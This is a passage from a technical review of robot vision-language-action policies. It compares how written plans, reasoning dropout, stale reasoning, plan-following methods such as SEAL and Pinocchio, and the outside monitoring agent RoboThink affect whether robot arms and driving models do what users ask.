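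Their remedy was to teach the VLA more kinds of command. They started from BridgeData V2, a large collection of real robot recordings, and used other models to label each stretch of movement in several styles:

- the whole task, such as "put the carrot in the pot"
- a subtask, such as "reach for the carrot"
- a simple motion, such as "move left"
- a path for the gripper, in pixel coordinates
- a point, such as "grasp the object at [x, y]"
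- combinations of these

This turned about 38,000 original task labels into nearly 2 million commands. In training, a randomly chosen command replaces the usual instruction. The planner can then point to a screw that the VLA doesn't recognize by name, or tell the arm to move up and left. With these commands, the score rose to 80% on the screw task and 84% overall. The 20-point overall gain over the subtask-only system is about three standard errors, and the two systems differed only in which commands the planner could use.

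In another experiment, a person replaced the planner and could send a new command at most once every two seconds. When the person could use every style of command, the robot succeeded in nearly every trial. Paths and points worked best for unfamiliar objects, and simple motions were the best single style overall. Someone correcting a plan-only robot may therefore need to change the form of the command as well as its content. If the arm keeps going to the orange after "reach for the apple", giving it a point on the apple has a better chance of working than repeating the sentence.

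The simple motions also show what the arm loses without the instruction. After "move left", the gripper usually moves left and down towards something it can grasp, because that is what followed such movements in the recordings. Chen, Bhatia and colleagues note that with two objects on the same side, the arm may reach for either. If both fruits lay to the left, the arm could no longer use the user's request for an apple to choose between them.

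Even so, withholding the instruction doesn't seem to lower performance. On a different set of tasks, a fine-tuned planner that wrote its reasoning and then a command for this VLA succeeded in 84.6% of trials. Embodied Chain-of-Thought, whose action stage receives both the instruction and the reasoning, succeeded in 77.5% after training on the same demonstrations. The difference could be due to chance, and the first system also had richer commands. The researchers suggest that an action stage without the instruction has fewer chances to learn misleading associations between the task's wording and the motion.

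### Commands that the action stage can use

Hu and colleagues measured the effect of what they call orchestration, the parts of the system around the action stage, such as what information the planner receives and when it can send a new command. In simulation, they compared a VLA that received the user's instruction directly with two plan-only systems built on the same VLA. The simple one had a planner without memory or extended reasoning. The better one had both, along with text descriptions of the scene that included contact data from the simulator.

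| Tasks | Instruction given directly | Simple hierarchy | Better hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 69.6% | 69.6% | 78.2% |
| Long | 25.3% | 40.6% | 67.1% |
| Indirectly worded | 50.9% | 66.5% | 80.9% |

Having the simple planner rewrite the instruction made no difference on short tasks, but it helped with indirect requests such as "put the sourest fruit in the bowl", which a planner can turn into a command about a lime.

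In a different test, they replaced the VLA with a scripted controller. The script used the simulator's own data to carry out almost any short command perfectly, but it did nothing unless the command contained a known verb and known nouns. With the full orchestration around the script, the robot succeeded in about 95% of a set of difficult long tasks. Removing parts of the orchestration, such as the scene descriptions or the memory, could cut the success rate to nearly zero.

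A learned VLA wouldn't necessarily fail in the same way. The script stops when it can't interpret a command, whereas the GR00T checkpoints that Jang and colleagues tested always moved and often completed some other task. With a learned VLA, the simple hierarchy still completed 40.6% of the long tasks. The scripted test shows how completely a plan-only robot depends on commands its action stage can use, but the size of the drop is specific to the script.

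Fine-tuning can make a VLA worse at following a planner's commands. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned a small Google DeepMind VLA on demonstrations from the same simulator they tested it in. When a planner directed the model, its success rate fell from 63.4% to 54.6% on short tasks and from 41.3% to 7.5% on long ones. In other experiments, training π0.5 on a single instruction reduced success from 73.3% to 32.0%. They attribute the losses to poorer instruction following, since a planner's commands vary in wording and fine-tuning can make a VLA sensitive to small changes in wording. A test that used only the sentences from training could miss this problem.

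The form of the plan also affects how often the robot succeeds. In *VLA-OS*, Gao and colleagues gave their separate action model correct plans on LIBERO-Long and reset the scene before each subtask. The robot completed 84% of subtasks with plans in language, 90% with a picture of the goal, and 93% with visual location codes. If subtasks failed independently, a sequence of four would succeed about 50% of the time with language and 75% with the visual codes.

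These scores don't show how closely the robot followed its plans, because the action model also received the instruction and could often recognize the LIBERO-Long task from the scene. Giving the action model visual plans for the wrong object would be a better test.

### Reasoning in training only

The opposite design removes the plan. Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, asked why reasoning helps robots at all, and whether they could keep the benefit without generating it at every step. They considered three explanations:

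- Learning to write the reasoning improves the network's internal representations, for example by making it keep track of where the relevant objects are.
- Having the reasoning in view during training makes the actions easier to learn, like a worked example that the network later does without.
- The extra tokens give the network more computation before it acts, whatever they contain.

If the first explanation is right, a robot should keep most of the benefit when it skips its reasoning at run time. If the third is right, meaningless tokens should help as well. The researchers designed training recipes to separate these possibilities. The most important is reasoning dropout, which removes the reasoning from some of the training examples. The loss for one example is

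$$\mathcal{L} = \begin{cases} -\log P(R \mid O, I) - \log P(a \mid R, O, I) & \text{with reasoning} \\ -\log P(a \mid O, I) & \text{without reasoning} \end{cases}$$

The network learns to write reasoning, to act on it, and to act without it, so at run time it can go straight from the image and the instruction to the action. Xie and colleagues apply a similar principle when they replace the target in 15% of training cases.

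They tested all the recipes on LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks, in its standard form and with moved objects and distractors. They then tested the two best new recipes on a real arm, using tasks based on BridgeData V2. Of the policies in the table, only Embodied Chain-of-Thought generated reasoning during these trials.

| Training recipe | What the network learns to predict | LIBERO-90 | Real arm |
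|---|---|---|---|
| Plain VLA | Actions | 67.4% | 50.5% |
| Embodied Chain-of-Thought | Reasoning, then actions from it | 76.6% | 77.5% |
| Reasoning dropout | The same, with reasoning missing from some examples | 76.4% | 60.4% |
| Reasoning pre-training | Reasoning alone, and later actions alone | 72.8% | 69.4% |
| Co-training | Reasoning in half of the examples, actions in the other half | 69.3% | – |
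| Scaffolding | Actions only, with reasoning supplied in some examples | 70.3% | – |
| Thinking tokens | Actions, after 100 to 300 meaningless tokens | 63.4–63.9% | – |

The meaningless tokens lowered success, which suggests that extra computation is not the main benefit, at least for this small model. Scaffolding scored 6.1 points below dropout. It differs only in lacking the term $-\log P(R \mid O, I)$, so the network never learns to write the reasoning. Co-training, in which the network learns to write reasoning but never to act on it, scored 7.1 points below dropout. The largest gain in simulation came from learning both to write reasoning and to act on it.

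On LIBERO-90, the dropout policy did about as well without reasoning as Embodied Chain-of-Thought did with it. Chen, Belkhale and colleagues suggest that the reasoning for a given LIBERO task varies so little that the network can memorize it. Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern on LIBERO-Long. Their model succeeded in 66.0% of trials without planning. Adding planning only as a training target raised success to 68.0% with language and 71.0% with visual codes. When a single model had to generate the plan and act on it, success fell to 60.5% with language and 52.5% with visual codes. Gao and colleagues think that mistakes in the long plans spread into the action stage, which in that version did not receive the images or instruction directly.

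The real arm was harder because its tasks and training data were more varied. Dropout without run-time reasoning scored 17.1 points lower than Embodied Chain-of-Thought. Dropout did well with some unfamiliar objects, putting a watermelon on a towel in 83.3% of trials, compared with 66.7% for the reasoning policy. But it put a screw in a bowl in only 16.7% of trials, compared with 66.7%. It failed mainly by choosing the wrong object or colliding with something, errors that a labelled box or a described movement could prevent.

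Skipping the reasoning saves a lot of time. On the same graphics card, the plain VLA produced 3 to 4 actions per second and Embodied Chain-of-Thought produced 0.3 to 0.5. The researchers report a threefold speed-up, but they measured it against an optimized version of Embodied Chain-of-Thought on a more powerful card. That version reached 1 to 1.2 actions per second.

They recommend full reasoning where success matters most and dropout for narrow sets of tasks. For varied tasks, they prefer pre-training, which can also use reasoning examples without matching actions.

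### Corrections without a plan to correct

A robot that skips its reasoning can't be misled by a bad or tampered-with plan, but it also gives people no plan to correct. They can only reword the instruction, and in Zawalski and colleagues' experiment, policies corrected that way improved less than policies whose plans were corrected.

Without a written plan, a person watching the robot also loses a warning. Someone who reads the mistaken plan "reach for the orange" can stop the arm before it moves. Otherwise, the error first shows when the arm reaches. A co-trained network has learned to write reasoning and could still do so for people to read. But its action stage never learned to use that text, so the text might agree with the motion without affecting it. Editing "orange" to "apple" in the text would therefore give no reason to expect a different motion.

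With reasoning dropout, the user can turn the reasoning back on at run time. This might suit a robot that normally works alone and switches to reasoning when a person steps in. Comparing success rates with the reasoning on and off doesn't establish whether an edited plan would then redirect the arm, as the studies of DeepThinkVLA showed. Training a network to act without its reasoning could also weaken the reasoning's influence when it is present.

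### Reasoning that lags behind the scene

Some systems keep both texts but reuse old reasoning to save time. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast ECoT*, started from the observation that Embodied Chain-of-Thought repeats itself. In 1,110 recorded episodes, only 8.4% of the plan changed on average from one step to the next. Their method therefore generates all the fields of the reasoning at once. For each field $r_i$ at step $t$, the model uses the new image and the earlier fields from the previous step:

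$$r_i^t \sim P(r_i \mid O^t, I^t, r_{<i}^{t-1}), \qquad a^t \sim P(a \mid O^t, I^t, R^{t-1})$$

The action depends on the current image and on reasoning from the previous step. In an asynchronous version, the robot acts as soon as its next action is ready, while the reasoning updates in the background and may be more than one step old.

If the apple rolls between steps, the action stage has an image of its new position and a box around its old position. If the user changes the request, the new instruction takes effect at once while the old plan is still in use, so the robot briefly has an instruction and a plan that disagree, as in a conflict test. A plan-only robot would continue with the old request until its planner sent a new command.

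The table shows success rates on the four LIBERO suites and on a real arm, where each method had 180 trials. The second row shows results for the shortcut that Zawalski and colleagues had tried.

| Method | Time per step on the real arm | LIBERO | Real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embodied Chain-of-Thought | 5.6 s | 70.3% | 64.0% |
| Upper fields updated every 5 steps | 4.3 s | 66.5% | 47.8% |
| Fast ECoT | 2.5 s | 80.0% | 63.3% |
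| Fast ECoT, asynchronous | 0.7 s | 77.5% | 70.0% |

Holding the upper fields for five steps lowered the success rate on the real arm by 16.2 points, about three standard errors. This is much stronger evidence than the 25 trials in which Zawalski and colleagues found no loss. But old reasoning can't always be harmful, since the asynchronous version also uses it and had the highest success rate on the real arm. Perhaps it does well because it replaces each field as soon as a new one is ready. Its shorter pauses might also help.

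Outdated positions may do more harm than outdated plans. On LIBERO-Object, success fell from 83% with ordinary Fast ECoT to 75% with the asynchronous version. Duan and colleagues think this is because the layout of the objects matters more in that suite. A drop of 8 points in 100 trials could be chance, but an asynchronous version of the original method also lost 7 points there. Neither asynchronous version lost more than 2 points on any other suite.

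They also measured how much the actions depended on the reasoning. They stopped the reasoning after the first $i$ of its $N$ fields, made the model produce an action $A_i$ at once, and compared it with the action $A$ that followed the complete reasoning:

$$AF_i = \lVert A_i - A \rVert_1$$

The researchers call this action faithfulness. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the two actions' numbers. A large distance means that the fields after the $i$-th affected the movement. Fast ECoT scored about the same as the original for most fields, and the asynchronous version generally scored lower. The researchers attribute the lower scores to its reasoning being further out of date, so that the action depends on it less.

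Like Xie and colleagues' sensitivity, the measure leaves out the direction of the change. Unfinished reasoning is also unusual input, and that alone could disturb the action. In support of this, the distance was notably small when the model had generated no reasoning at all, so the model can apparently produce much the same action from the image and the instruction alone. Duan and colleagues attribute the small distance to the model's origins in OpenVLA, which never reasoned. Substituting a plan that targets a different object, at a fixed delay, would better show how much control the old reasoning has.

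Timing matters more in plan-only systems, because their action stage receives no language except the current command, even when that command is stale. Hu and colleagues found that leaving a command in force for too long caused timeouts on tasks with several steps, and they recommend returning to the planner every 4 to 8 seconds. They also tried ending each command when a detector reported it complete, and then added errors to the detector's output. An error rate of 10% did no harm. At higher rates, false reports of completion did far more damage than missed completions, probably because the planner moved on while the object was still on the table.

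## Making the robot's actions match its stated plan

A robot arm that receives only its plan can still do something else, as it did in Chen, Bhatia and colleagues' screw task. Two methods try to make actions match the plan in policies that receive both the instruction and the plan. SEAL, which Wu and colleagues developed for robot arms, does not change the policy's weights but chooses among several possible movements while the robot runs. Pinocchio is a network that scores a driving model's reasoning to provide a reward in training. Both methods make behavior match the stated plan more often, but neither compares the plan with the user's instruction.

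### Ten attempts at the same plan step

Wu and colleagues trained π0 on LIBERO demonstrations with added plans. The model writes a list of all the steps in the task, the steps it has completed, and the step to do now, such as "pick up the soup". It then produces action chunks until it is ready to write again. SEAL intervenes after each new plan:

1. The policy begins ten movements from the same image, plan and instruction. They differ because each starts from different random noise.
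2. Each movement runs in its own copy of the simulator. The policy receives new simulated images as it goes, and continues until it would write its next plan.
3. When a movement ends, GPT-4o receives the first image of the episode, two images of the final state and the current plan step. It judges whether the robot has completed that step.
4. The robot carries out the first movement that GPT-4o accepts.

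If a single attempt completes the step with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^{10}$$

For $p = 0.3$, this is 97%. An unreliable policy can therefore do very well, as long as it sometimes gets the step right and GPT-4o recognizes when it has.

The tests used the ten tasks of LIBERO's Long suite, four altered versions of them, and 13 new tasks that recombine familiar ones. For example, the demonstrations might show a robot putting soup and tomato sauce in a basket, while the new task is to put soup and butter in it. Each task had 50 trials.

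| Test | Plain π0 | π0 with reasoning | With SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 85% | 89% | 97% |
| Reworded instructions | 73% | 86% | 95% |
| Objects described differently | 72% | 81% | 91% |
| Objects added or replaced | 84% | 91% | 98% |
| New background and camera angle | 28% | 25% | 45% |
| New combinations of tasks | 16% | 38% | 53% |

(On the original tasks, the results for individual tasks average 91% for the reasoning policy, so SEAL's gain there may be 6 points, not 8.)

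The new combinations are the most relevant test here because they start from the same scenes as the demonstrations. A robot acting from visual habit would fetch the usual objects regardless of its plan, and SEAL can reject those movements. Another selector also chose among ten candidates, but it scored short action chunks using a learned estimate of future success. It did no better than plain π0 on the new combinations or with the new camera angle.

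SEAL can't choose a movement that the policy never proposes. When Wu and colleagues trained the policy on only the ten Long tasks, it succeeded in 16% of trials on two new combinations with SEAL and 18% without it. With the new camera angle, plain π0, which writes no plan, put a bowl in a drawer and closed it in 72% of trials. The reasoning policy did so in 2% of trials without SEAL and 32% with it.

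All of these tests took place in simulation, where the robot could predict the result of each movement exactly, so the method looks better than it would on a real robot. In effect, the robot had up to ten tries at each step and kept the first one that worked, while the policy without SEAL had one. Any policy that could undo its mistakes would probably get some of the same gain. A real robot would need a learned model of the world or a detailed digital copy of its surroundings, and errors in either would reduce the benefit.

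The delays are also longer than the average time per step suggests. Ten candidates raise that average from 147 to 347 milliseconds, but each GPT-4o verdict takes 7 to 10 seconds, which the average spreads over the many steps that one verdict covers. A real arm would have to wait for at least one verdict before beginning each part of its plan.

### A critic that grades the reasoning link by link

Pinocchio's developers distinguish functional reasoning, which improves a policy's performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the policy reached its decision. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful. For example, reasoning dropout helped a policy that wrote no reasoning when it ran. They also compared Alpamayo 1.5's explanations before and after reinforcement learning on 200 samples, and found that better explanations did not reliably come with better paths.

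The driving model that they trained receives an image and a navigation instruction. It writes a description of the scene, a justification for its next maneuver, and a decision about speed and direction, followed by 24 waypoints for the next six seconds. Pinocchio estimates whether each of five links is consistent:

- the image and the description
- the description and the justification
- the justification and the decision
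- the decision and the waypoints
- the justification and the waypoints

Checking the description against the image tests grounding, and the other links test whether the reasoning is coherent down to the path.

The developers collected 40,000 examples to train the critic. A quarter were annotated recordings, and another quarter were the driving model's own outputs. For the third quarter, the developers replaced one part of each example with the same part from a different scene. For the rest, Gemini rewrote one part to introduce a contradiction. Gemini 3.1 Pro then labelled every link. On a sample of 100 examples, its labels matched the majority view of four people in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the link. Pinocchio, a much smaller model, learned to reproduce the labels with 87% accuracy, averaged over consistent and inconsistent cases.

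The reward for one output is

$$r = -D + \sum_{e=1}^{5} \log p_e + r_{\text{format}}$$

where $D$ is the average distance between the planned and recorded waypoints, $p_e$ is the probability Pinocchio gives that link $e$ is consistent, and the last term penalizes badly formatted output. The logarithms make a single broken link expensive. Five links at 0.8 contribute −1.1, while four at 0.95 and one at 0.05 contribute −3.2. The difference costs as much as about two extra meters of path error.

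The developers trained on American roads and tested on about 20,000 scenes from German ones. Gemini judged the consistency of the outputs.

| Reward in training | Average path error | Outputs consistent throughout |
|---|---|---|
| None, demonstrations only | 6.12 m | 27.7% |
| Accurate path | 4.17 m | 43.4% |
| Agreement with the annotated reasoning and path | 4.28 m | 57.5% |
| Accurate path and Pinocchio's score | 4.32 m | 61.4% |

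Training with Pinocchio's score raised consistency by 18 points over the path reward alone, but increased path error by about 4%. Gemini scored consistency in the test and also labelled the examples Pinocchio learned from, so the driving model was in effect trained on the judgments of the model that tested it. This makes its 3.9-point lead over the reward for matching the annotations less impressive.

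The lead of Pinocchio's reward over the annotation reward also came entirely from the last step, where the driving model turns its decision into waypoints. With Pinocchio's reward, the waypoints matched the model's written decision in 82.5% of outputs, compared with 78.3% for the annotation reward. But the model's description of the scene matched the image in only 69.2% of outputs, compared with 76.9%.

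These scores measure how well a model's reasoning agrees with its path, but they don't show whether the path depends on the reasoning. The developers acknowledge that a model could produce reasoning perfectly consistent with its path and still compute the path without using that reasoning. Edits like Manalu and colleagues' would test this directly.

### Five rare hazards against three

The developers expected faithful reasoning to matter most in unusual situations. They took 66 of the German scenes and used Gemini to add one hazard to each, such as a fire on the road, a vehicle driving the wrong way or a fallen cyclist. Each model drove both the original and the altered scene. Gemini then compared the model's two responses, but was not told what the hazard was meant to be. It scored the reasoning, the path and the overall match between them from 0 to 2, and only a 2 counted as a success.

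| Model | Reasoning responded | Path responded | Both, consistently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with Pinocchio | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |
| Trained for an accurate path | 16.7% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
| Trained to match the annotations | 9.1% | 21.2% | 4.5% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |

The developers report a 1.6-fold improvement over Alpamayo 1.5, at 7.6% versus 4.6%. With 66 scenes, that means five successes versus three. A difference of two scenes is far too small to support a claim about rare events in general. Alpamayo 1.5 is also a different model with different training, so the fairer baselines are the two that started from the same weights. Each of these also succeeded in three scenes.

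The path scores are somewhat better evidence of an effect. The model trained with Pinocchio responded appropriately in 21 scenes and the one trained only on path accuracy in 16, though that gap could still be chance. The path was also only loosely connected to the reasoning. The Pinocchio model's reasoning fully recognized the hazard in only 12 scenes, so in at least 9 of the 21 the car responded appropriately even though its reasoning had not fully recognized the hazard.

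### The best reach for the wrong fruit

Wu and colleagues justify SEAL by arguing that the robot's plan is usually right and that the arm fails to carry it out. When they trained their policy on the smallest dataset, all of its plans on familiar tasks were correct. They add that an outside agent could easily correct a wrong plan, though SEAL itself doesn't include a way to do this.

Suppose the user says "pick up the apple" and the policy writes "pick up the orange". Of ten simulated movements, four end with the apple in the gripper, three with the orange, and three with nothing. Wu and colleagues fill the only text slot in GPT-4o's prompt with the current plan step, so GPT-4o looks for an orange. It rejects the four movements that picked up the apple, as the user asked, and accepts one of the three that picked up the orange.

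The effect could be large for a policy that seldom follows its plan. InstructVLA reached its plan's goal in 16.42% of Huang and colleagues' conflict trials. With ten independent attempts and a perfect judge, at least one attempt would reach that goal in

$$1 - (1 - 0.1642)^{10} \approx 83\%$$

of trials. Attempts from the same starting point tend to fail together, so the real figure would be lower. Still, selection could turn a policy that mostly stalls in a conflict into one that mostly carries out the wrong plan. GraspVLA, which already followed its plan, would hardly change.

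SEAL would help with a different error, the one in Zawalski and colleagues' hammer example. GPT-4o would compare the word "screwdriver" with a picture of a gripper holding a hammer and should reject the movement.

Like SEAL, Pinocchio doesn't check whether the robot's plan follows the user's instruction. None of the five links it checks includes the instruction, and Gemini didn't receive the instruction when it labelled the examples. In the fruit table example, the critic might receive an accurate description of an apple and an orange, a justification that the orange is within easy reach, a decision to pick up the orange, and a path that ends at the orange. Every link is sound, so the output would earn nearly the highest score the critic can give. The critic could still detect a description that called the orange an apple, because that contradicts the image.

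The full reward indirectly checks whether the model follows the instruction. If the navigation instruction is to turn left but the model plans to drive straight on and its waypoints match that plan, they will end up far from the recorded left turn, and the path term will penalize the model. This check works only in training, where a correct recording is available. The rival reward for matching the annotations comes closer to a direct check because its judge receives the driving objective along with the reference and the model's output, but the judge still scores only how well the output matches the reference.

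Kwok, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning*, built a system that chooses actions starting from the user's instruction. Before the robot moves, a vision-language model rephrases the instruction in several ways. A VLA generates several action chunks for each version, and a trained verifier scores how well each chunk fits the wording and the image. In simulation, this beat further training of the policy on the same data by 22 points on familiar tasks and 13 on unfamiliar ones. If the user asks for an apple, such a verifier should give a reach for the apple a higher score. But it compares the movement with a rephrased instruction, so a rephrasing that changed "apple" to "orange" could lead it to favor the wrong movement too.

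### What closer agreement does to errors

Making the robot follow its plan more closely usually raises its success rate even if some plans are wrong. Let $q$ be the probability that the plan serves the instruction, and $f$ the probability that the robot achieves the plan's goal. When the robot departs from a wrong plan, let $h$ be the probability that it does what the user wanted anyway. Then

$$\text{success} = qf + (1-q)(1-f)h, \qquad \text{wrong task completed} = (1-q)f$$

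Raising $f$ increases success whenever $q > (1-q)h$, which is always true if more than half of the plans are right. Raising $f$ also increases the share of trials in which the robot completes the wrong task.

Suppose 95% of plans are right, $h$ is 0.5, and a method like SEAL raises $f$ from 0.80 to 0.97. Success rises from 76.5% to 92.2%. The robot completes the wrong task in slightly more trials, 4.9% instead of 4.0%, but those trials grow from 17% of all failures to 62%. Most of the remaining failures are then smooth, deliberate reaches for the orange, which an observer may find harder to recognize as failures than a fumbled grasp.

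In *From Reasoning to Action*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to write its intended movement and next waypoint as numbers before it acts, then rewarded the action stage for matching both. Unlike SEAL, the policy needs only one candidate movement when it runs. The gripper command agreed with the written plan in 91.8% of cases, up from 69.8%, and average success on one benchmark rose from 47.5% to 51.8%.

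The method helped less after the robot had made a mistake, because the robot's reasoning became unreliable in the unfamiliar states that followed. In some runs, Zhang and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the stated movement when it was wrong.

| Policy | Insert a flower | Handle a chemistry tube |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 24% | 22% |
| Trained to match its plan | 26% | 30% |
| Original, with corrected plans | 52% | 40% |
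| Trained to match its plan, with corrected plans | 66% | 52% |

Averaged over the two tasks, training for agreement raised success by 5 points when the policy used its own plans and by 13 when GPT-5.6 Sol corrected them. Correcting the plans without the extra training raised it by 23. Two tasks are too few to estimate these effects precisely, but in these results the quality of the plan mattered more than how closely the arm followed it. Following bad plans more closely did not lower success here, presumably because the robot was likely to fail in those states anyway. The errors in the plans were also about how to move, not about what the user wanted.

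In *In-Context VLA*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a failure in which a robot arm acted on a wrong detail in its policy's reasoning. The policy had to open a cabinet whose door opened to the left, but its reasoning had the door opening to the right, so the arm approached the wrong side and failed. The researchers attribute 57.9% of this policy's failures to reasoning that didn't fit the scene, although they assigned the causes by hand and did not rerun the trials with the reasoning corrected.

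SEAL would handle the cabinet better than a method that rewards matching the stated movement. SEAL uses GPT-4o to check the outcome, so it would reject a movement that left the door shut. Rewarding the match would make the robot go to the wrong side more reliably. Neither method helps if the robot's plan is to open the wrong cabinet.

Adding the user's instruction to GPT-4o's prompt would take little work, but the model would then have to decide which plans to reject. Simply comparing object names would block sensible first steps, such as moving an orange off the apple. TRUST, the correction method from *When Reasoning Helps Action*, doesn't make this judgment either, because its added model never receives the instruction. The judgment requires a system that has the instruction and can follow the task as it unfolds, such as the separate agent in *RoboThink* (2026), which monitors the robot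 for wrong goals as well as wrong movements.

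## A separate agent that checks the robot against the user's request

SEAL and Pinocchio can favor a well-executed wrong plan because neither compares the plan with what the user asked for. Policies without a written plan have a similar gap. Jang and colleagues note that once their robots had started, nothing in the policy checked whether the motion was still the requested one, and they conclude that this check must come from outside the policy. *RoboThink* describes such a check, in which a general-purpose vision-language model, called the agent, has the user's request, monitors the robot through a camera, and steps in when the robot is doing something else.

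The policies in these experiments don't write a plan in words, so the disagreement is between the user's request and the instruction the policy receives. For example, the user may want the milk, but the robot has misheard and acts on an instruction to fetch the cream cheese.

### What the agent can change

The agent, by default Claude Opus 5.5, runs after each of the first three action chunks and then after every fourth chunk. On LIBERO the robot carries out ten motor commands per chunk, so the later checks are 40 commands apart. At each check, the agent receives the user's request, recent camera frames, and a table comparing the hand's commanded and actual movements. It reports whether the robot is doing the requested task and whether something is pushing the hand off course.

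If the goal is wrong or the request is indirect, the agent writes a short, explicit command that replaces the policy's instruction. If the motion is faulty, the agent gives feedback such as "push right, slightly". The motion faults in the main experiments are drifts, which are fixed offsets added to every motor command.

Explicit commands also avoid negation, which OpenVLA handles poorly. In Srivastava and Aqlan (2026), *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, OpenVLA received prohibitions such as "do not put the bowl on the stove" and carried out the forbidden task in 95 of 120 trials. For a robot with this weakness, "pick up the milk" is a safer instruction than "the milk, not the butter".

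### Why the robot first retraces its motion

A new instruction often fails when the robot is already partway through another task. In *DeRail*'s tests on LIBERO's Goal tasks, π0.5 completed the new task in 90.0% of trials when the instruction changed after 10 steps, but in only 34.4% when it changed after 25. The researchers also trained a policy to respond to "remain still", but when they gave that instruction mid-task, the gripper often kept moving toward the nearest object. In demonstrations, a gripper next to an object almost always goes on to grasp it, so a policy that sees a similar image tends to continue the grasp.

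Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Causeway*, measured how much a new instruction changed a robot arm's motion as it approached an object. The effect shrank by a factor of 10 to 100 before contact. On a real arm, a new instruction worked in 42.9% of trials when given during the approach and in 14.3% when given just before the grasp.

RoboThink's remedy is to retrace the arm's movements before acting on the new instruction. The robot executes its past commands in reverse order and with opposite signs, keeping its gripper open. This needs no training. Wang and colleagues' results support the idea. When they placed the arm directly in a good starting pose for the new task, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 95.0% of trials after an interruption at step 30, but in only 49.4% after the first task was complete, partly because the objects had moved. Retracing the arm's path doesn't put objects back or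 reverse permanent changes, such as a cracked egg.

Drift causes another problem. If each command $a_i$ comes with an offset $\delta$, then going forward for $n$ commands and retracing them leaves the arm displaced by

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i+\delta)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}(-a_i+\delta)=2n\delta$$

Retracing doubles the error instead of removing it. RoboThink's tests of misheard and changed tasks had no drift, but another result fits this calculation. When the robot undid its motion every time a request was reworded, success fell from 73% to 68% without drift and from 81% to 59% with constant drift. The developers attribute the loss to undoing correct motion, but that doesn't explain why the loss was so much larger with drift.

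One alternative to retracing is to steer the policy's internal state until the arm reaches a familiar pose for the new task. Wang and colleagues did this and raised success in simulation from 3–26% to 47–65%, depending on the model. Another is to train the policy to choose between continuing, rolling back and moving on to the new goal, as *SwitchVLA* (2025) describes.

### Tests with a wrong goal

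RoboThink's developers tested two policies, an unmodified Cosmos Policy and a version of Fast-WAM that they had trained to use feedback. In the "misheard" tests, the policy received the instruction for another task or object, and only the agent had the real request. In the "changed" tests, the correct instruction arrived after three chunks. Each result for these tests covers 45 simulated episodes, and success always means completing what the user wanted.

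| Test | Fast-WAM without the agent | With it | Cosmos Policy without the agent | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misheard task | 0% | 96% | 0% | 100% |
| Misheard object | 53% | 98% | 44% | 98% |
| Changed task | 7% | 91% | 20% | 100% |
| Changed object | 71% | 100% | 47% | 100% |
| Reworded request | 51% | 73% | 76% | 90% |

The misheard task is the most informative test because it uses the Goal suite, where only language determines the task, and because the agent had to notice the error. The misheard objects come from the Object suite, where Fast-WAM fetched the right item about half the time after being told to fetch a different one, probably out of visual habit. In the changed tests, the experimenters' software supplied the correction, so the results show the benefit of undoing but not whether the agent can detect a mistake.

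When the robot undid its motion only after the agent reported that the robot was doing a different task, success on misheard tasks was 56% for Fast-WAM and 76% for Cosmos Policy. Success rose to 96% and 100% when the robot also undid its motion the first time the agent rewrote an instruction that differed from the user's request. That rule requires software that can detect the difference between the instruction and the request, and such software could compare them before the robot moves. The lower figures are therefore a better guide to what the agent can achieve only by watching the robot.

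### Teaching the policy to use feedback

Fast-WAM is a world action model, a policy built on a video generator. Its large world module $W$ processes the image and the instruction as if to predict the next frames, and a smaller action module turns the result into motion. Simply adding feedback to the instruction made Fast-WAM worse. Without drift, even a 38-word note with no useful information lowered its success rate from 96% to 51%.

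RoboThink therefore keeps the two texts apart. The world module receives only the instruction $I$, while the action module also receives the feedback $r$:

$$a \sim P(a \mid W(O, I),\, O,\, [m_1, I, m_2, r])$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are learned role markers, vectors that identify the text after them as instruction or feedback.

To create training data, the developers ran the policy under various drifts and had the agent produce an estimate $\hat\delta$ of each one. The network learned to output the corrected motion $a - \hat\delta$. But each recorded state came with only one piece of feedback, so the network could partly predict the correction from the state. In half of the examples, the developers therefore replaced the feedback with a description of a different drift and changed the target motion to match. The same image could then appear with "push right" and a movement to the right in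 one example, and with "push left" and a movement to the left in another.

| Version | Success, constant drift | Success, random drift |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM alone | 9% | 42% |
| Feedback added to the instruction, no training | 0% | 16% |
| Trained, both modules receive feedback | 2% | 42% |
| Trained, only the action module receives it | 22% | 53% |
| With role markers | 47% | 56% |
| With altered feedback as well | 82% | 80% |
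| The same, with eight times as many episodes | 87% | 84% |

Unlike ordinary demonstrations, the altered examples pair the same scene with different texts and different correct motions. Training on them also made the policy respond to the meaning of the feedback. When the experimenters reversed the feedback, the planned motion reversed too, whereas the policy without this training moved the same way for both. This is good evidence that training data can make an action stage depend on a second text. However, the feedback described only small corrections, and the developers didn't test feedback that pointed towards a different object from the instruction.

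### Compared with reasoning inside the policy

The developers also compared their system with AW-0, the policy from *Agentic World Action Models* (2026), which generates a plan in code along with predicted video and actions. They ran six two-armed tasks in simulation, with 20 episodes each.

| Policy | Constant drift | Random drift | No drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | 7% | 35% | 82% |
| AW-0 | 11% | 37% | 75% |
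| AW-0 with the agent's feedback in its instruction | 13% | 37% | 75% |
| RoboThink | 73% | 60% | 84% |

AW-0's built-in reasoning gave it little protection against drift. But unlike AW-0, RoboThink had a policy that had learned from feedback about drifts and an agent whose prompt mentioned that drift was possible. The comparison therefore doesn't show that reasoning works better outside a policy than inside it.

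It also doesn't show how the agent handles wrong goals, since AW-0 always received the right instruction. Testing a misheard request would not have settled the matter either. If a policy receives only "fetch the cream cheese", it cannot infer that the user wanted milk. The outside agent succeeds there because it has information that the policy lacks. A more relevant test would give a reasoning VLA the right instruction, substitute a wrong plan, and see whether the agent catches the error.

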